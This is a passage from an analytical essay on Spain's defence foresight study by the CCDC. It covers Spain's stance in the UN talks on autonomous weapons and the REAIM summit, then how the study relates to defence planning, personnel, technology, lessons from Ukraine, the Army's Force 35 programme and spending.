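The revision is not a statement of government policy, and according to its imprint page, the author is solely responsible for its opinions. Spain's diplomats have since taken a clearer position.

In September 2025 Spain was one of 39 parties to the CCW that, along with three observer states, joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). They said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. They noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase close to the CCDC's "appropriate degree". They also said there was wide support for the draft's "two-tier" approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. By backing the draft as a basis for talks, Spain accepted that some weapons may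 need a ban, which goes further than the CCDC did in 2019. Only 14 of the European Union's 27 members joined the statement, so Spain was not following a common EU position.

Spain then hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its foreign and defence ministries organised the summit, and more than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations attended. According to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), Spain stressed that people must keep responsibility and control "at all times", especially over the use of force. This wording is firmer than the CCDC's "at present", but it doesn't define control either.

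The summit's declaration set out 20 non-binding principles. Particle.news' *35 Nations Back Military AI Principles at REAIM Spain Summit* reports that 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed it, including Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not. Particle.news does not name Spain among the signatories. Spain probably endorsed the declaration, since it hosted the summit and wanted to take the pledge into UN forums, but neither account confirms this.

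Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, pointed out that the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul had not produced binding rules either. In heise's report on the debate, *Artificial Intelligence*, Denise Garcia of the REAIM Global Commission called for binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons and a ban on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Garcia also hoped the EU would agree on a common position for the UN talks.

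Support for those talks grew during 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) records that more than 70 states backed the draft as a basis for negotiations by September. The expert group agreed on a text that month. In October, seven countries formally proposed negotiating a new protocol, with 25 days of meetings in 2027. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Spain was not a sponsor, though this does not mean it opposed the proposal.

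The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. That week, 98 countries backed a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, according to observers cited in ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The most detailed account, Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), is by a campaigner for binding rules. In this account, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the other phrase.

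The conference therefore agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it fell short of the binding deal the UN secretary-general had wanted in 2026. Neither ABC News nor Løvold mentions Spain's part in the conference, so the 2025 joint statement remains the clearest evidence of what Spain wants. Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. In 2025 Spain offered to negotiate within the CCW, which does not commit it to joining talks elsewhere.

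## How the study is meant to shape the armed forces

### From strategy to equipment

In principle, Spanish defence planning works downwards from general policy to particular units and weapons:

1. The government's National Security Strategy sets out the country's interests and the threats to them.
2. The prime minister's National Defence Directive and the defence minister's Defence Policy Directive turn this into defence policy and open a planning cycle.
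3. The CCDC's study describes the environment in which the forces will operate and the changes they need.
4. The chief of the defence staff directs military planning, which settles what capabilities the forces should have.
5. The Army, the Navy, and the Air and Space Force design units around those capabilities, and the ministry buys the equipment.

There is good evidence that the study is linked to the policy documents above it. The CCDC writes that the 2022 revision follows the general lines of the 2021 National Security Strategy, and names the two defence directives of 2020 as the start of the current cycle. The revision's footnotes also match each of the three operational contexts to a part of the strategy.

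The CCDC calls the study a "rigorous starting point" for military planning but gives no example of a requirement or purchase that began with it. The Ejército de Tierra's *Resumen ejecutivo 'FUERZA 35'* presents the Spanish Army's modernisation programme, Force 35, as its response to the military planning process. Evidence is missing that the people running that process used the study. They may well have done, since the CCDC now belongs to the Joint Staff, and planning papers that could show this often stay unpublished.

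The revision came out about two years into the cycle, so anyone making decisions before then had only the 2019 edition. The CCDC's idea of publishing in the year before each new cycle would solve this problem.

### MIRADO-I and a driverless supply vehicle

The CCDC organises its recommendations with MIRADO-I, a checklist for building a military capability. The letters stand for the Spanish words for materiel, infrastructure, personnel, training, doctrine, organisation and interoperability. The table applies the CCDC's general recommendations of 2022 to a hypothetical driverless Army vehicle that takes ammunition to troops near the front and brings back the wounded.

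| Factor | What the CCDC recommends | What it could mean for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Materiel | Standard platforms with sensors for predictive maintenance | Mechanics can replace a part before it fails |
| Infrastructure | Depots with terminals for networked autonomous vehicles | The vehicle needs somewhere to load and recharge without a driver |
| Personnel | New specialities and better conditions for technical staff | The Army needs fewer drivers and more technicians |
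| Training | Exercises that combine simulators with real systems | Troops practise for a lost radio link or a wrong delivery |
| Doctrine | Faster updates that look beyond past wars | Rules say when the vehicle may travel without a link, and whether a medic must go with the wounded |
| Organisation | Flatter structures and delegated decisions | Either the brigade's logistics unit or the company at the front controls the vehicle |
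| Interoperability | Common requirements from the start of a programme | Allied units can recognise the vehicle, and civil emergency services can use it after a flood |

Buying the vehicle covers only part of the first row. If the Army can't keep its technicians, even good vehicles will stand idle. The checklist is good for spotting such omissions, but it doesn't show planners which factor to fix first when money is short.

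The Army also uses the MIRADO-I checklist to measure progress. Rojas Martínez (2025), in *Fuerza 2035*, explains that the Army grades each factor separately at each stage of its programme. Personnel and training get percentages, with anything above 85 per cent counting as optimal, while grades for doctrine range from missing or obsolete to being put into practice. Separate grades are sensible because an average could hide a brigade with new vehicles and no trained crews. However, MIRADO-I is a general planning tool and allied forces use a very similar one, so these grades are not evidence of the study's influence.

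### People, ideas and tools

In the Ministerio de Defensa's 2019 edition, the CCDC took a simpler model from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who held that a force must adjust its "people, ideas and tools", in that order. Tools come last because they do not fight wars by themselves. The CCDC fitted its checklist into this model, with people covering personnel, training and organisation, ideas covering doctrine and wider thinking about war, and tools covering materiel and infrastructure.

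Ideally, a force's tools, ideas and bureaucratic structures would improve together, from version 1 to version 2. The CCDC warned that forces often end up with "Tools 3.0" while their ideas are still at version 1.5 and their structures at 1.0. This would happen with the supply vehicle if its software could plan a new route in seconds but an officer at brigade headquarters still had to approve the change in writing. The ammunition would arrive little sooner than before, even though the Army had paid for faster planning.

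The warning is sound, but some imbalance is unavoidable and even useful. The 2019 edition acknowledges that technology sometimes gives rise to new ideas, and soldiers can hardly write good doctrine for a machine they have never used. It makes sense to accept the imbalance in one unit first, as the Army has done since 2019 with a brigade of the Spanish Legion. According to Rojas Martínez, the brigade tests drones, vehicles and command networks before other units receive them.

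In 2022 the CCDC added organisation as a fourth element and said that keeping all four in step was perhaps the greatest challenge. It thought new tools were arriving faster than ideas or recruits' profiles were changing, and suggested more movement of staff between the forces and civilian life. In the 2019 edition it had preferred gradual adaptation to "transformation", which it likened to revolution, but in the revision it accepted that constant adaptation may not be enough in some areas.

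### Troop numbers, skills and ranks

The CCDC wrote in the 2019 edition that technology and automation would allow the armed forces to reduce personnel. This would help Spain, where demographic decline makes recruitment harder. In 2022 the CCDC was more cautious, still citing automation and autonomous systems as reasons to rethink the size and distribution of the forces, but also pointing to new work in cyberspace, outer space and the cognitive domain.

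López Calderón, who signed the revision's foreword, has since asked for more people. In *Conflictos futuros. Operaciones Multidominio* (2024), a lecture he gave as chief of the defence staff, he described personnel as clearly insufficient in both quantity and quality, and said new tasks and digital systems required more military and civilian staff than the forces had. However, in *La "Fuerza 35"*, Colonel Baeza López expects each of the Army's planned new brigades to have more combat power with fewer people.

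Both could be right if brigades shrink while cyber and space units grow, but automation would then redistribute personnel more than reduce their number. Any reduction will also take time. The Ejército de Tierra's *THE ARMY MOVES TOWARDS THE 4.0 ERA* said that Army brigades would keep their current numbers at nearer dates such as 2024, while they were still acquiring the technology.

The forecast about skills is more convincing. The CCDC expects the forces, which have long preferred generalists, to need more analytical and technical staff and more specialised careers. It considers recruiting and keeping such people one of the greatest challenges of the coming years, because civilian employers want them too. If conditions do not improve, the forces could be training technicians for private companies. Its remedies include better pay and family life, short-term contracts, more use of reservists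 and outsourcing. A contractor who maintains the supply vehicles in peacetime may be unwilling to follow them to the front, a risk of outsourcing that the CCDC does not discuss.

These technologies could either decentralise command or centralise it. Both editions favour flatter structures in which junior leaders act on a commander's general intention without waiting for detailed orders. But the 2019 edition says hierarchies are unlikely to disappear, and the revision says authority must still run from political leaders to the troops. A shared network also lets a general watch a platoon in real time and give it orders. López Calderón expects senior levels to direct some tactical actions, and junior levels to take larger decisions when an opportunity arises or they lose contact. Automation therefore won't decentralise command unless senior officers also refrain from intervening when the network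 allows it.

### The ten areas of change

The 2019 edition and the 2022 revision each end with ten areas in which the forces may need to change. The headings are nearly the same, so the table shows where the emphasis differs.

| Area | Emphasis in 2019 | Emphasis in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic agility | Avoiding big units that take months to deploy | Anticipating threats, deciding faster and tracking objectives |
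| Logistical footprint | Simpler supply chains and less fuel | Predictive maintenance, hybrid engines and lower emissions |
| Operating and support costs | Shared components | Funding for a weapon's whole life, and more multinational purchases |
| Military personnel | Moving troops between specialities | Matching numbers in each speciality to new tasks |
| Talent | Attracting and keeping good people | Placing people where they contribute most |
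| Technological superiority | National industry and European programmes | The same, with national financial support |
| Surveillance and analysis | Early identification of threats | Faster processing and sharing of information |
| Cyberspace, cognitive domain and outer space | Stronger space systems | Deterrence, counter-intelligence and public communication |
| Interoperability | Full integration of Spain's own forces first | Common standards with allies, and exercises with civil authorities |
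| Organisation | Structural changes to carry out the other nine | Continuous adaptation, including changes to the law |

The headings barely changed between the two lists, despite a pandemic and a major European war in between. The CCDC may have identified lasting needs, but the headings are also broad enough to fit almost any events. Neither list ranks the areas or specifies costs, deadlines or who is responsible. A planner with money for either more technicians or a surveillance satellite could use either list to justify either choice.

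No area on the list is devoted to AI. Autonomous systems are mentioned under personnel, as a reason to redistribute troops, and under surveillance. This fits the CCDC's view that technology is decisive only when doctrine and training change with it, but it also means the list can't be used to check whether the forces are adopting AI fast enough.

### The technology gap

In the revision, the CCDC argues at length for technological superiority. It reasons that more and more actors can obtain advanced technology, so a force that falls well behind will struggle to compensate. Civilian industry now leads much of the innovation, often with products that also have military uses. The CCDC thinks the European Union will very probably fall further behind the United States in defence. Allied forces might then find it hard to operate together, even within NATO.

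The last step in the argument needs more support than the CCDC gives it. Forces with equipment of different ages can work together if they share technical standards, and even two very modern forces can fail to work together if their systems use incompatible formats. The danger is greater when speed matters. If an American headquarters sends out targets by software in seconds and a Spanish artillery unit needs several minutes to enter them by hand, the commander may give the targets to another unit, leaving Spanish troops with a smaller role in the coalition.

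To narrow the gap, the CCDC wants companies involved from the moment the forces define a need. It also recommends closer work with universities, more flexible purchasing and joint European programmes. These measures should help, but the CCDC does not address the difficult choice between buying American systems, which might keep Spain closer to US forces, and buying Spanish or European ones, which would support local industry and leave Spain freer to act alone.

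Reliance on private companies brings a similar problem. López Calderón gives the example of Starlink, a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's forces depend on for command and control. The network's owner restricted its use to defending Ukraine's own territory. He concludes that Spain should move gradually towards owning or controlling the space systems essential to its defence. That is a good approach for satellites, but it is much harder to apply to AI, where a few foreign companies build the most capable models.

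The CCDC was also inconsistent about what Spain can achieve. In the 2019 edition, it wrote that superiority over competitors could no longer be assured, so the armed forces would have to get their advantage from talented, well-prepared people. In the same chapter, it told the armed forces to commit to technological superiority. Superiority may still be worth aiming for, but a prudent planner would design a force that could fight without it.

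### Two assumptions after Ukraine

The CCDC saw a trend towards fewer but better weapons, but said forces must keep at least enough to cover the areas where they might fight. That minimum is based on geography and does not account for losses, which can matter more in a long war.

An army that starts with 100 advanced vehicles, loses five a month and receives one replacement a month has 52 after a year. An opponent that starts with 100 simpler vehicles and loses ten a month but builds ten still has 100. Each advanced vehicle may be better, but the army can no longer be in as many places.

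López Calderón drew a similar lesson from Ukraine, though he did not mention the study. He said that sophisticated weapons will not be decisive if a force has too few or cannot replace its losses quickly, and he recommended combining them with simpler, cheaper ones. He also warned against generalising from a single war, but the point about replacement applies to any long war between capable opponents, so the trend the CCDC described is a poor guide for designing a force. The revision contains the beginnings of a better approach, since the CCDC also recommends reserves, spare capacity and a national industry able to meet the most critical needs. It also suggests that many small units may be harder for an enemy to deal with than a few heavy ones.

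The other assumption is that conventional weapons will probably be used less, because hybrid strategies and information operations will dominate future conflicts. This may be true by number of incidents, since cyberattacks and disinformation happen every day and large wars between states are rare. But one large war can do more damage than years of hostile acts in the grey zone, so frequency is a bad measure of how much to prepare for a threat. According to López Calderón, Russia meant its 2022 invasion to be the last phase of a hybrid campaign, but it turned into a full-scale conventional war.

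The CCDC hedged this forecast heavily. It wrote that the conventional military balance was still a determining factor in world politics, and that an enemy might attack because a country had neglected its conventional forces. It therefore repeated its 2019 advice to keep them, above all for deterrence. The war in Ukraine supports this advice much more than it supports the forecast. The forecast alone might have led a planner to cut the artillery, but following the advice would have left the armed forces reasonably well prepared.

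### Force 35

The study's influence is most likely to show in the Army's Force 35 programme, which is built around a new kind of brigade that can fight without outside help for critical tasks. Rojas Martínez lists more than 30 drone systems per brigade, AI to process the information they collect, and rockets with a range of 120 to 140 kilometres. The Army would rather have fewer, fully equipped brigades than many with gaps in their equipment, which is close to the CCDC's preference for quality.

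But the published study cannot have started the programme. Baeza López dates the conceptual phase to early 2018 and the first experiments to November 2018, while General Alejandre signed the study's first foreword only at the end of December. The Army also published its own study of the 2035 land environment in 2018. Academia de las Ciencias y las Artes Militares (2022) mentions the Army chief's "Vision 2035" directly after the futures programme that produced the CCDC's study, so the two probably share a background. Drafts of the CCDC's study may also have circulated before it was published.

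Other influences could explain the resemblance. *FUERZAS TERRESTRES 2035*, a set of slides by the Army Staff (Estado Mayor del Ejército), lists among the reasons for change the VUCA environment, the defence planning process and alignment with British, French, American, German and Italian programmes. One of these programmes is the American Third Offset Strategy, which the CCDC also used in 2019. Two Spanish documents that draw on the same American strategy will agree on many points even if neither was based on the other.

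The war in Ukraine has had a clearer influence on Force 35. Baeza López describes four missions for the force: controlling territory and population, fighting fast and decisive land operations, supporting allies, and deterrence. Rojas Martínez reports a fifth, a permanent presence to defend Spanish territory, which the Army added after its experiments and particularly because of Ukraine. This mission involves recovering lost conventional capabilities and preparing for shortages of people and supplies in a long war. The CCDC had already recommended keeping conventional forces, but the Army seems to have acted because of the war.

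The programme is also running late. Baeza López gave 2024 as the date for its first milestone, a "Possible Force" with some of the new equipment, but by 2025 Rojas Martínez was giving 2026. The later milestones are still set for 2030 and 2035, which leaves four years between the first and second instead of six.

### Citations, strategies and money

Direct citations of the study are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that Spanish planners use it. Rojas Martínez cites the 2022 revision for its account of the operating environment, but he is a Chilean colonel and his country's defence attaché in Spain, so his citation is evidence of foreign readership. The CCDC's August 2025 bulletin also links to the revision, but this shows only that the centre still refers to its own work.

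DaSCI, a Spanish research institute for data science and AI, has a project on the military field called *Analysis of trends in the use of Artificial Intelligence*. It applies its results to the "future terrestrial operational environment 2035", which is the name of the Army's own land study. The project therefore probably belongs to the Army's work and is weak evidence that the CCDC's study has had influence.

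The CCDC took its 2022 list of technologies from the 2020 defence technology strategy, so the documented influence runs from the strategy to the CCDC. The CCDC's ideas could in turn influence the strategy's update, which Foro de Empresas Innovadoras expected in 2025–2026. The defence ministry also adopted an AI strategy in 2023, a year after the revision called for AI tools. The timing is consistent with the revision having influenced that strategy, but NATO had adopted its own AI strategy in 2021, which gave the ministry a reason to write one anyway.

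The government announced the largest sum in April 2025, an extra 10,471 million euros to raise defence spending to 2 per cent of GDP that year. Close to a third was for telecommunications and cybersecurity, in line with the CCDC's priorities. But 2 per cent was a long-standing NATO target, and allied pressure explains the total better than a foresight study does. The CCDC had also asked for stable and predictable funding, and the plan only partly met that request. Spain was still running on an extended 2023 budget because it had no new one, and the Army cannot know from a large increase in a single year whether it will be able to pay its technicians in 2030.
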